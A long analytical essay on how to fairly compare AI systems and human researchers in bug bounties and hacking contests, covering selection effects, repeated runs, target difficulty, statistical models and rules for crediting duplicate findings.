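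For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios. The AI teams had an advantage of 3.2x overall, which fell to 2.84x among the top 25% of teams, 2.3x among the top 10% and 1.69x among the top 5%.

Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solve. Suppose 10% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve one challenge, while half of each group solves another. The AI-to-human ratios are 10 and 1, so the average advantage is 5.5x. Yet the AI teams solve an average of 0.60 challenges and the human teams 0.51, a difference of only 18%.

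The overall figure also depends heavily on teams that solved nothing. Of the 958 human teams, 441 solved at least one challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the solve rate was 16% for human teams and 27% for AI teams, an AI advantage of about 1.7x.

Teams also chose which group to join. Setting up an agent takes skill and commitment, while anyone curious could sign up as a human team, so the 3.2x figure reflects both the effect of AI and differences between the teams that chose to use it and those that didn't. Hack The Box's later data suggest that this selection matters. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that 68% of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, although agents made up only 2.7% of registered accounts. Agents may help teams do well, or strong teams may adopt them sooner, and Hack The Box says the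 data don't establish that AI improved performance. The company also doesn't describe any check that NeuroGrid's human-only teams avoided AI. If some of them used it, the reported gap would understate AI's benefit.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-augmented team solved 32. This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems, because there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI-augmented ones. If both groups were equally skilled and no teams tied, the overall winner would come from the human group 89% of the time (958 ÷ 1,078). The 1.69x figure has a similar weakness. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, the figure is based on about six AI-augmented teams and 48 human ones.

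NeuroGrid's challenges were also prepared tasks, so teams never had to choose a promising website or convince an owner that a flaw mattered. The event is reasonable evidence that supervised agents help teams solve set problems, but it is much weaker evidence about uncurated tasks, where an entrant may spend days on a site with no flaws left to find.

### Agents left alone in a student contest

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 newly written challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four AI agents working without supervision, running each with the same three models for a total of 12 configurations.

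The best configuration, a proprietary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. Its developers ran it themselves and told it little more than to solve each challenge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 4,600 with the same model, tying with the third-placed human team. At the low end, an agent called Cybench scored 300 with the much weaker Haiku 3.5.

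Second place was impressive, but it wasn't won against experts. Of the 41 people in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Many of them also had access to the same models as the agents, so the contest compared agents working alone with a mixed group of people, many of whom were using AI. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, which Bajaj and colleagues used on Windows drivers, so the ranking shouldn't be used to estimate what agents can do now.

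The chat logs show that "a person using AI" can cover a wide range of ways of working. Most participants had expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but most often they pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran the commands it suggested and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command. Someone working like this contributes little that an agent couldn't do for itself. Others gave the assistant their own theories and observations. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the less experienced. These categories relied on participants' own accounts of their experience and on one researcher's reading of the logs.

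The proprietary agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed, with a person helping. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have put the agent first. In one case, the person told the agent to read a program's code instead of trying to run it, then supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. A few hints can evidently help an agent succeed where it had failed. But the agent also got an extra attempt at challenges the developers knew it had failed. Without another unaided attempt for comparison, the whole gain can't be attributed to the person's help.

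### Counting the effort

Suppose that Mira, a researcher working without AI, searches the ticket shop during the same ten days as Tern. She makes 8 valid findings, compared with Tern's 20. For simplicity, everyone's time costs $100 an hour, and the shop lets both entrants claim the same flaw.

| | Tern | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 20 | 8 |
| Elapsed time | 10 days | 10 days |
| Labour during the search, including review | 40 hours, $4,000 | 56 hours, $5,600 |
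| Model spending, ten parallel runs | $8,000 | $0 |
| Engineering beforehand | 60 hours, $6,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $18,000 | $5,600 |
| Findings per day | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Findings per $1,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Tern reports more findings per day, but Mira reports more per dollar. An owner who needs to fix a site before a big sale might prefer Tern, while one with a small budget might prefer Mira.

The result also depends on which costs count. If Tern published only its model spending, each finding would seem to cost $400, compared with $700 for Mira. Including staff time and engineering raises Tern's figure to $900. But the engineering work, which cost $6,000, may be reusable on other sites. If Tern spreads that cost over ten targets, its total falls to $12,600, or $630 per finding, and it beats Mira on both measures. No single way of dividing such costs is correct, so a comparison should list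 them separately and let readers work out the total they need. The table also leaves out the years Mira spent building her skills and scripts.

Elapsed time can hide large differences in labour. Infosecurity Magazine reports that two-thirds of the researchers in Bugcrowd's survey hunt for bugs part time, and more than 40% do so for under ten hours a week. Ten days might therefore mean 14 hours of work for one person, while an AI system with ten parallel runs could run for a total of 2,400 hours. An hourly price, such as the one the Stanford researchers gave for their agent ARTEMIS, is useful only alongside the number of hours and the number of findings.

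Even published times can be hard to interpret. Hack The Box calculated that NeuroGrid's AI teams were 43% faster than human teams, using the median time for each challenge among teams that solved it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few very slow solutions raised the AI teams' mean. Tang and colleagues report that their best agent reached 4,900 points in roughly four hours, but its average times for all 17 challenges add up to almost 15 hours. The shorter figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved.

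The study's ranking also reverses when scores are divided by cost. The proprietary agent spent about $95 on model use, including its failures, while Claude Code spent about $57. The proprietary agent therefore earned roughly 51 points per dollar and Claude Code 80. These costs exclude hardware, which was also unequal. The proprietary agent ran on a 64-core server with 756 GB of memory, and Claude Code ran on an 8-core virtual machine with 7.4 GB.

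But Claude Code's result was the best of six versions of its instructions. If each of the other five cost about as much to run, the researchers spent around $345 to get that score, or 13 points per dollar, which puts the proprietary agent ahead again.

### Many runs against one attempt

Language models don't behave in exactly the same way each time, so repeated runs give an agent more chances. If each run finds a particular flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

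1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 20% chance of finding a flaw in one run has an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten runs. A researcher with a 50% chance in a single attempt is much more likely to find the flaw than the agent is in any one run, but would look worse when compared with all ten runs together.

Running an agent ten times is fair if its owner would use it that way. YesWeHack quotes an example from the security researcher LiveOverflow that supports this. In the example, a large model has a 90% chance of finding a flaw, and a small one has a 50% chance at a tenth of the price. Ten runs of the small model would cost the same as one run of the large model and, if independent, would have a 99.9% chance of finding the flaw at least once. But the runs share a model, so they may all miss the same thing. They can also produce ten times as many false alarms. In a capture-the-flag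 event, the correct flag automatically identifies the successful run, but in a live programme somebody has to check every report.

Picking an agent's best run afterwards inflates its result. Suppose an agent's runs average 5 findings each, with a standard deviation of 2, and are roughly normally distributed. The best of ten runs will average about 8. A researcher who makes 6 findings in her only attempt has beaten a typical run, but she would lose to the one the company chose to publish. The organiser should fix the number of runs in advance and report them all. The organiser can then compare typical runs with typical human attempts, or the pooled findings of ten runs with those of ten people, including the full cost of both.

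In the student contest, the best AI configuration did far better than the average one. It took second place and solved 71% of the challenges, while the 12 configurations in Tang and colleagues' study solved 33% on average and the human teams 25%. These averages include some weak models and many human beginners, but they suggest a much smaller AI advantage than the second-place finish does.

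## Choosing targets so that difficulty does not decide the result

Entrants who put in equal effort can get very different results if one of them searches easier targets. This happens routinely in live programmes, because entrants choose their own targets and nobody makes sure that the targets are equally difficult.

### What makes a target easy or hard

Target difficulty depends on which flaws remain and how easily an outsider can reach them.

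| Feature | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the programme | It opened last week | It has run for years |
| Earlier searches | Few people have looked | Hundreds have, and staff have fixed what they found |
| Code changes | A new feature came out yesterday | The code hasn't changed for a year |
| Source access | Entrants can read the code | They see only the running site |
| Defences | Requests go straight to the application | A firewall blocks unusual requests |
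| Size of scope | Hundreds of sites | One login page |
| Type of flaw | A quick test confirms it | Only someone who understands the business would notice it |

The same target can be easy for one entrant and hard for another. A firewall that blocks rapid requests is a bigger obstacle to an AI system that sends thousands of them than to a researcher who sends fifty. Results on one kind of target also may not carry over to another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which AI models attacked known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the article, David Brumley of Bugcrowd points out that people have audited Chrome for years and warns that the same models might perform differently on a web application.

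The best evidence on recent code comes from browsers. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 security reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. They used rediscovery to estimate difficulty, reasoning that a flaw is probably easy to find if a second person reports it independently. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, and 4.3% of those in development releases, which are mostly for testers.

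Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws are easier to find in development releases than in stable ones, even though the rediscovery rate was twice as high in stable releases. About six and a half times as many outside researchers reported flaws in the stable releases, and those flaws took longer to fix (81 days against 12), so there were many more chances for rediscovery. Atefi and colleagues adjusted for these differences by eye, however, and the Firefox figures are less clear. Rediscovery rates also differed between types of flaw, and permission mistakes had the highest rate in Chromium.

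### Why discoveries slow down as a programme ages

In 77% of new bug bounty programmes, researchers found a valid flaw within 24 hours, according to HackerOne (2019). Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied what happened next in 35 public programmes on the platform. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch, then fell roughly in proportion to

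1 / t^0.4

where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme's weekly discoveries in its twentieth week are about 40% of those in its second. An AI system that searched in week 2 and a researcher who searched in week 20 would have faced quite different tasks, though a results table would show the same target for both.

The curve describes the typical programme, but individual programmes can differ. Twitter's programme produced discoveries at an almost constant rate, while discoveries in the programme run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. The data end in February 2016, long before AI systems took part. An AI system that searches every new programme within hours of launch could make the early peak steeper.

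Discoveries can fall because researchers move elsewhere, even if the remaining flaws are no harder to find. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Pay also affects the number of reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that after Google roughly tripled its top reward in July 2024, reports of flaws in its most sensitive systems rose by an average of three a month, with no significant rise in two Google programmes that kept their old rates. The rise probably reflects extra effort, not easier targets. Discoveries per hour of searching would measure difficulty better than discoveries per week, but platforms don't record the hours.

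Individual researchers also run out of discoveries in any one programme. On the curves that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a researcher's tenth paid find was about 1.4% as common as a first within a single programme, and about 9% as common across all programmes together. Their explanation is that each researcher has a particular set of skills, and finding more gets much harder once they have found what those skills allow.

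### How entrants end up on different targets

An entrant that can move quickly between programmes therefore has an advantage, and AI systems can do this at a scale that people can't, as XBOW did with its ranked list of sites. In 2025 they did well on flaws that software can easily confirm, such as cross-site scripting and, according to HackerOne, remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a server. Shinobi's findings suggest that AI systems did well on a wider range of flaws by 2026, but an operator still gains by sending its system where flaws are easy to confirm.

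People choose their targets in more varied ways. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 bug hunters to rate what matters when they pick a programme. Scope ranked first and familiarity with the technology fourth, well ahead of the programme's age or how many others were searching it. In 24 interviews, 12 hunters preferred newer programmes and 6 preferred older ones. One favoured a programme with modest rewards because they found more flaws in a programme they knew well, while another chose unpaid programmes because their flaws were easy to find. The human group in a comparison may therefore include specialists who have spent years on one hard product as well as people looking for quick finds.

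Private programmes admit only the researchers they invite. On HackerOne, invitations depend on reputation, Signal and Impact, and they stop once a programme has received its target number of reports, so access also depends on timing (*Invitations*). Bugcrowd's *We are consistently asked "How Do I Earn Private Program Invitations?"* requires at least half of a researcher's submissions over the previous 90 days to be valid. Nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought that private programmes had fewer competitors, though three thought they were just as crowded.

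Early success can therefore lead to better opportunities, which lead to more success. Under a change GitHub (2026) announced in July, one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones qualify a researcher for a permanent private tier, where a high-severity flaw earns $20,000 instead of $5,000. If two equally skilled researchers start together and one happens to find a critical flaw in the first month, that researcher can then spend four times as long on each high-severity finding for the same hourly pay. The public programme also limits newcomers below GitHub's Signal threshold to four initial submissions. After a year, the two researchers' totals would reflect that first month as well as their skill.

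### How the choice of targets can reverse a result

In a hypothetical comparison, AI systems and human researchers each make 100 searches of equal length. A search succeeds if it produces at least one valid finding. The AI systems mostly choose easy targets and the humans mostly choose hard ones.

| | AI systems | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 45 of 90 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Hard targets | 1 of 10 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
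| All targets | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The AI systems lead by 22 percentage points overall, yet the humans do better on both easy and hard targets. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises because 90% of AI searches were on easy targets, compared with 20% of human searches.

Applying each group's success rates to the same mix of targets removes the effect. With equal numbers of easy and hard targets, humans succeed in (60 + 15) ÷ 2 = 37.5% of searches and AI systems in (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30%. If the humans had searched the AI systems' mix, they would have succeeded 55.5% of the time instead of 24%.

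The table shows that the AI systems' large overall lead came from the targets they searched. The corrected figures don't establish that humans are better, because the AI systems' result on hard targets comes from only ten searches. The humans' lead of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance.

Someone also has to decide, before seeing the results, which targets count as hard. If the organiser labelled targets as hard because the AI systems had failed on them, the AI systems would do badly on hard targets by definition.

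### Making the targets comparable

Random assignment is the most dependable way to keep difficulty from deciding the result, because it balances even features that nobody thought to record. The organiser lists the targets and draws lots to decide who searches which. If an entrant abandons a hard target, that target must still count as a failure, or the entrant could improve its success rate by giving up early.

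With few targets, chance can still produce an unfair split. If 4 of 10 targets are hard and each side gets 5 at random, one side will get at least three of the hard ones 52% of the time. The organiser can prevent this by sorting the targets into strata, or groups with similar features, and drawing lots within each. Strata might separate new programmes from old ones, or targets with public source code from those without. In the example above, each side would get two hard targets and three easy ones.

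Strata also help when entrants have already chosen their own targets, as in the reversal example. The analyst calculates each entrant's success rate within each stratum, then combines the rates using the same weights for every entrant. This corrects only for the features that define the strata. If the AI systems chose the easiest targets within the easy stratum, the comparison would still favour them.

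Matching goes further by pairing individual targets. If two ticket shops launched in the same month with similar software and rewards, one could go to an AI system and the other to a researcher. Close matches are rare, though, and one shop may have had a far more careful developer. It helps to use many pairs and to toss a coin for each to decide which target the AI system gets.

Comparing two entrants in the same programme over the same period avoids the need to find a second programme of matching difficulty. Both entrants face the same product, scope and defences. The period has to be short because owners repair flaws as reports arrive. In the browser data, developers had fixed 20% of flaws within five days of the first report. Both entrants also need the same invitations and account privileges, since a private tier can mean they are effectively working in different programmes.

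All of these remedies stop entrants from choosing their own targets, although choosing well is part of a bounty hunter's skill. An owner who wants to know who would find more flaws in one product should assign the target, but an investor who wants to know who would earn more across the whole market should let entrants choose.

### Separating ability from difficulty with a model

When entrants have searched different but overlapping targets, a statistical model can try to estimate ability and difficulty together. The simplest is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where pupils of differing ability answer questions of differing difficulty. It gives the chance that entrant i succeeds on target j as

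P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the entrant's ability and bⱼ is the target's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is two units lower the chance is 12%.

In the reversal example, the humans' odds of success on easy targets are 12 to 8, or 1.5, while the AI systems' odds are 1. On hard targets, the odds are 0.18 for the humans and 0.11 for the AI systems. The humans' odds are about one and a half times the AI systems' on both kinds of target. In the model, this would be an ability gap of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 1.5.

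*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to results from 11 AI agents that each made four attempts at 250 tasks. The agents had to find and repair planted flaws without knowing what or where they were. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicted a 77% chance of success for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. Because every agent attempted every task, the model ranked them in the same order as their plain success rates. The model would be more necessary in a live programme, because entrants search different targets, but its estimates would also be less reliable.

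The model can compare two entrants only through targets that connect them. If AI systems search only new programmes and people search only old ones, adding 3 to every AI system's ability and 3 to every new programme's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. We then can't tell strong systems on hard targets from weak systems on easy ones. Economists have the same problem with wages, since high pay may reflect a productive worker or a generous firm. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that the two can be separated only by using workers who change firms, and that only firms connected by such moves can be compared.

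A connection can be indirect. If Tern's AI system and Mira have no target in common, but Ana has searched one of Tern's targets and one of Mira's, her results link them. The comparison then depends on how well Ana did on those two occasions. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) traces a bias in wage studies to such single links. One remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, which avoids extreme estimates but introduces another bias. With very few links, this could make AI systems and humans look equally able simply because the data contain little evidence either way.

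Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, worked out how much overlap the model needs when entrants are matched with targets at random. With 200 entrants and 200 targets, their theory implies that the network will probably break into unconnected pieces if each entrant tries fewer than about five targets, and reliable estimates require more than that. Their upper limit on the largest error doubles when the share of entrant-target pairs with a result falls to a quarter of its previous value.

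Real bounty data may not come close to meeting the model's requirements. In the Google programme that raised its rewards, 487 researchers accounted for 957 flaws over two years, or about two each, and very few of them also reported to the two comparison programmes. Bounty hunters also choose targets that suit them, whereas Peng and colleagues assume random choices. Platforms don't record searches that found nothing, and without those records the model can't estimate anyone's chance of success.

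A single ability score can also hide differences between agents. In CWE-bench, each of the top four agents led outright in at least one class of flaw. But *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with one ability score per agent against a model that allowed separate strengths by programming language and type of flaw, and the overall rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. Both studies tested only AI agents, which may differ from people much more than they differ from each other.

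The organiser can check whether there is enough overlap by removing each connecting entrant or target in turn and refitting the model. If removing one changes who comes out ahead, there is too little overlap to support a ranking, and the organiser should report only the results on shared targets.

### What an entrant already knows

Prior knowledge is a separate problem from target difficulty. Two entrants can search the same target in the same week, yet one may already know where its developers tend to make mistakes.

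An AI model usually can't have memorised a new flaw in a live programme, because nobody has published it. But its training data may include public reports of earlier flaws in the same product, so it may know which parts to examine first. People learn from these reports too. Of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they studied published reports, and 4 said the same attack could sometimes work on another programme.

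To check whether training data affected the AI system's results, the organiser can compare results on code from before and after the model's training cut-off. New code tends to be easier, so the organiser needs the human results as a control. If researchers' success rate rises from 30% on old code to 40% on new code, while the AI system's falls from 50% to 45%, the AI system has lost 15 percentage points relative to the humans. Knowledge of the older code would explain that loss, although the newer code might also happen to suit people better.

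Benchmark designers can check for memorisation more cleanly by keeping some tasks secret. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and held back 150. Agents' success rates on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average, but some gaps were larger. Hy4 Preview did 7.8 points better on the public tasks, which might suggest memorisation, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did 6.3 points worse on them, which memorisation can't explain. So gaps of this size can apparently arise from chance or from differences between the tasks. A gap should raise suspicion of memorisation only if it is well outside that range or grows after the tasks have been public for some time.

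For researchers, the equivalent is years spent with one product. Before the search begins, the organiser should ask how long each person has worked on the product and how many flaws they have already reported in it, then show results for veterans and newcomers separately. Newcomers to a programme can still have relevant experience. After Google raised its rewards, a small group of newcomers found unusually many flaws, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these researchers may have worked on similar software before. The organiser should therefore also ask about experience with similar products.

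AI companies should answer the same questions. If Tern's system searched the ticket shop last year and kept its notes, or if Tern's engineers adjusted the scaffold after seeing how the shop works, the system has experience that isn't in the model's training data. Running the system with the notes on one part of the shop and without them on a comparable part would show how much the notes help.

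## When entrants race to report the same flaw

Giving two entrants the same target in the same week removes differences in target difficulty, but in a bug bounty only one of them can be first to report each flaw. An entrant that always comes second may earn almost nothing, even if it finds every flaw. First-to-report credit therefore measures how fast entrants report flaws as well as which flaws they can find.

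### A race between two entrants

Suppose that Tern's AI system and Mira are both looking for a flaw in the ticket shop that either of them could find. The AI system finds such flaws at a constant rate of a per day and Mira at a constant rate of h. A constant rate means that the chance of finding the flaw in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. If the two searches are independent, the AI system wins at time t by finding the flaw at that moment, while Mira is still looking. Adding up over all possible times gives

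P(AI first) = ∫₀^∞ a e^(−at) × e^(−ht) dt = a ÷ (a + h)

If the AI system takes 2 days on average to find a flaw and Mira takes 8, then a is 0.5 and h is 0.125, so the AI system comes first 80% of the time. On a site with 50 such flaws, it would get credit for about 40 and Mira for about 10. But if Mira searched alone for 30 days, her chance of finding each flaw would be 1 − e^(−30/8), or about 98%, so she would find about 49 of the 50. The AI system would almost certainly find them all. It would therefore get four times as much credit as Mira in a race, even though it can find only about one more flaw than she can in a month.

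An 80/20 split depends only on the ratio of the entrants' speeds, so it doesn't show how good either one is. Slower entrants that took an average of 20 and 80 days to find a flaw would produce the same split, but searching alone, they would find only 78% and 31% of the flaws within 30 days.

Speed still matters to the shop, since attackers may be looking for the same flaw. But an owner deciding whether Mira alone could keep the site safe needs to know about the 98%. A comparison should therefore report how long each finding took separately from the number of findings.

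Real searches are less regular than those in the model. Mira might spend a week learning how the shop works and then find five flaws in a day. The AI system might find cross-site scripting flaws within hours but never notice a way to abuse refunds. Mira would then get credit for finding the refund flaw however slowly she worked, because the race affects only flaws that both could find.

The race also depends on when a report arrives rather than when someone notices the flaw. If Tern's staff spend two days checking each of the system's findings and Mira reports hers immediately, her share of the credit rises from 20% to 38%.

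### How one entrant changes another's score

Statisticians call it interference when one participant's result depends on what others do. In a bug bounty, every report takes credit away from anyone who later finds the same flaw, and every repair removes a flaw that others might have found. If five AI systems as fast as Tern's joined the shop's programme independently, and Tern stayed out, Mira's share would fall to about 5%. HackerOne's Kara Sprague told Help Net Security that competition to submit first lowers researchers' chances of being paid even when the advertised bounty stays the same.

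Credit also depends on when each entrant starts. With an eight-day head start, perhaps from an early invitation to a private programme, Mira would get 71% of the credit for the original 50 flaws instead of 20%.

An entrant who joins late can also distort a whole quarter's results. Suppose the shop's developers introduce one new flaw a day on average and repair each flaw as soon as someone reports it. Mira has been searching alone for months, so she finds about one flaw a day, and about eight usually remain. Tern joins halfway through a 90-day quarter.

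In the first 45 days, Mira makes about 45 findings. In the next 45, she makes about 10 and Tern makes 41, including most of the backlog. Mira finishes the quarter ahead by 55 to 41, although Tern made about four times as many findings as she did while both were searching. Her count falls by more than three-quarters from the first half to the second, although she works exactly as before.

Duplicate reports recover some of the information lost in the race. If the shop takes d days to repair a flaw after Tern reports it, and Mira doesn't know about the report, she has d more days to find the flaw herself. Her chance of submitting a duplicate is 80% × (1 − e^(−d/8)).

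| Days from report to repair | Mira reports it first | Mira reports a duplicate | Mira never finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| 14 | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| 30 | 20% | 78% | 2% |

Mira scores 20% in every row if only first reports count, but from 20% to 98% if all her valid findings count, depending on how quickly the owner repairs flaws. Duplicates are therefore good evidence that an entrant can find flaws, but a lack of duplicates is only weak evidence that it can't.

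A duplicate report counts as evidence only if the second finder worked independently. In open-source software, the fix may reveal the flaw because anyone can read the changed code.

### Three ways of sharing the credit

Bug bounties usually give the whole payment to the first reporter. Sprague says programmes now pay less, or nothing, for duplicates. Under HackerOne's reputation rules, a duplicate earns at most 2 points instead of 7.

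When several contestants choose the same target at Pwn2Own, the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, draws their order at random instead of letting them race. Each then has up to three ten-minute attempts. The rules for October 2026 give the advertised prize to the first contestant to succeed and close the target to everyone else, unless the organiser adds further winners, which it often does. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that prizes are smaller in later rounds but points for a unique success don't fall, and that someone with a bad draw can still finish with the most points.

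A "collision" occurs when a contestant uses a flaw that the vendor or organiser already knows about, and the organiser may then reduce the award. Results from the May 2026 contest in Berlin show how this differs from an unlucky draw. The prize for attacking either of the coding agents Codex and Claude Code was $40,000 and 4 points. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Ikotas Labs earned $20,000 and all 4 points for attacking Codex after another team had succeeded. Compass Security also earned $20,000 for attacking Claude Code, but only 2 points, because its attack shared a flaw with an earlier attempt.

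The draw for the order of attempts can affect a team's winnings more than the originality of its flaws. Origo's *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (2026) describes how three teams broke into Samsung's Galaxy S26 on the first day of the October contest in Cork, each using four flaws. Samsung already knew about three of the flaws used by each of the first two teams and one used by the third. The teams earned $31,250, $15,750 and $11,000 respectively, so the team with the fewest known flaws got the least money. The payments closely fit a rule that halves the $50,000 prize for a remote attack after each success and deducts an eighth for each known flaw. That rule is an inference, since the official rules leave reductions to the organiser. If it is right, the third team lost $37,500 because of its place in the draw and about $1,500 because of the known flaw.

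Pwn2Own also restricts who can compete. For the October contest, entrants normally needed at least $15,000 in past payments from the Zero Day Initiative, with up to ten exceptions, so a new AI company could have been excluded regardless of its ability. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that the earlier Berlin contest ran out of places.

Code-audit contests credit every finder, but each gets fewer points as the number of finders rises. On Code4rena, which runs contests for blockchain software, each of n finders of a high-risk flaw gets

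10 × 0.85^(n−1) ÷ n

points, and the report selected for publication gets 30% more. Before that bonus, a single finder gets 10 points, two get 4.25 each and three get about 2.4 each. CodeHawks' *Payouts* sets out a similar formula that starts at 5 points and uses 0.9 instead of 0.85. Cantina divides 10 points by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), which gives two finders 5.6 each. Another version of its documentation, Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, gives them only 4.5, so a published comparison should specify which version of the rules it used.

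*CA Bounty Distribution Rules* explains that HackenProof's formula is meant to stop people submitting the same finding from several accounts. Under Code4rena's formula, the extra discount would cut a lone finder's combined points from 10 to 8.5 if they also submitted from a second account. Two honest researchers who find the same flaw independently face the same discount, though it has little to do with their skill.

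To compare the three systems, suppose the ticket shop has five high-severity flaws, A to E. Tern finds A, B, C and D. Mira finds A, B, C and E, but she reports the three shared flaws after Tern. The bug bounty pays $10,000 to the first reporter of each flaw. At Pwn2Own, in this example, each flaw is a separate $10,000 target and a collision earns half. The audit contest divides $50,000 using Cantina's newer formula.

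| Credit rule | Tern | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Pwn2Own, if the draw puts Tern first each time | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Pwn2Own, if the draw puts Mira first each time | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Audit contest | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Tern and Mira each found four flaws, but the bounty makes Tern look four times as good, and Pwn2Own can favour either of them. Only the audit contest gives them equal credit, though Code4rena's bonus could make it unequal. If the judges selected all three of Tern's reports on the shared flaws, Tern would get 53% of the pot and Mira 47%, a difference that reflects how they wrote their reports.

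Audit contests still suffer from interference. If Ana joins and finds only A, B and C, those flaws are worth less to everyone, and Tern's payment drops from $25,000 to about $19,700. Payments on Sherlock, another audit platform, likewise depend on an entrant's share of all the points awarded. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* describes a partial remedy for the platform's rankings. The total number of points available rises with the entrants' past scores, which reduces the disadvantage of competing against a strong field.

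### How often searchers find the same flaw

First-to-report credit would do little harm if entrants rarely found the same flaws. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris, at Harvard, estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws in data from browsers, Android and other widely used software had a second independent finder within a year. Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, studied a private collection of more than 200 previously secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% a year. The Harvard data came from products in which many people were looking for flaws and reporting them, while Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public. Atefi and colleagues' rate for stable Chromium releases falls between the two estimates, and their rate for development releases is just below both, though neither rate covers a fixed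 year.

All of these figures predate current AI systems, and they depend on how many people were looking. They don't measure the chance that one capable searcher will find a particular flaw.

In 2026, open-source maintainers began describing much faster rediscovery of flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, senior Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) says that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days needed to merge a fix. Another contributor had seen several groups that used language models report the same flaw before its planned disclosure. Neither gives a rate, and maintainers would probably notice a burst of duplicates more readily than a long series of unique reports.

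A dissenting contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Twelve reports are too few to show that duplicates are rare. Even if 22% of such reports were duplicates, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in twelve.

According to Childs, 24 demonstrations worked on the first and third days of Pwn2Own in Berlin, and 6 of them involved at least one flaw that someone had already found. That is a quarter of the successful demonstrations, not of the flaws, because many attacks combined several flaws.

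The rate also varied greatly between targets. All three successful attacks on Claude Code on those days were collisions. The four contestants who gained higher privileges on Windows 11 each earned full points, which implies that none of them repeated a known flaw. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) says that the flaws in the coding agents tended to share underlying causes, and attributes some collisions to the luck of the draw.

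All the contestants Trend Micro's author asked had used language models at some stage, if only to write up their attacks. Berlin had no comparison group without AI, so it is unclear whether the models caused the collisions. Collisions may also occur because people searching a new type of product try the same obvious ideas.

AI systems don't find every flaw that another searcher has found, either. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. The AI tool Strix ran autonomously for almost 12 hours and missed it. One missed flaw can't establish a rate, but it is a reason to doubt the mailing-list claim that any flaw found by a language model should be treated as public knowledge.

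### Giving every finder full credit

An independent party could timestamp each report, pass it only to the owner so that submissions stay sealed, and give every finder one full credit. Tern and Mira would then score four each, and Ana's arrival wouldn't change their scores.

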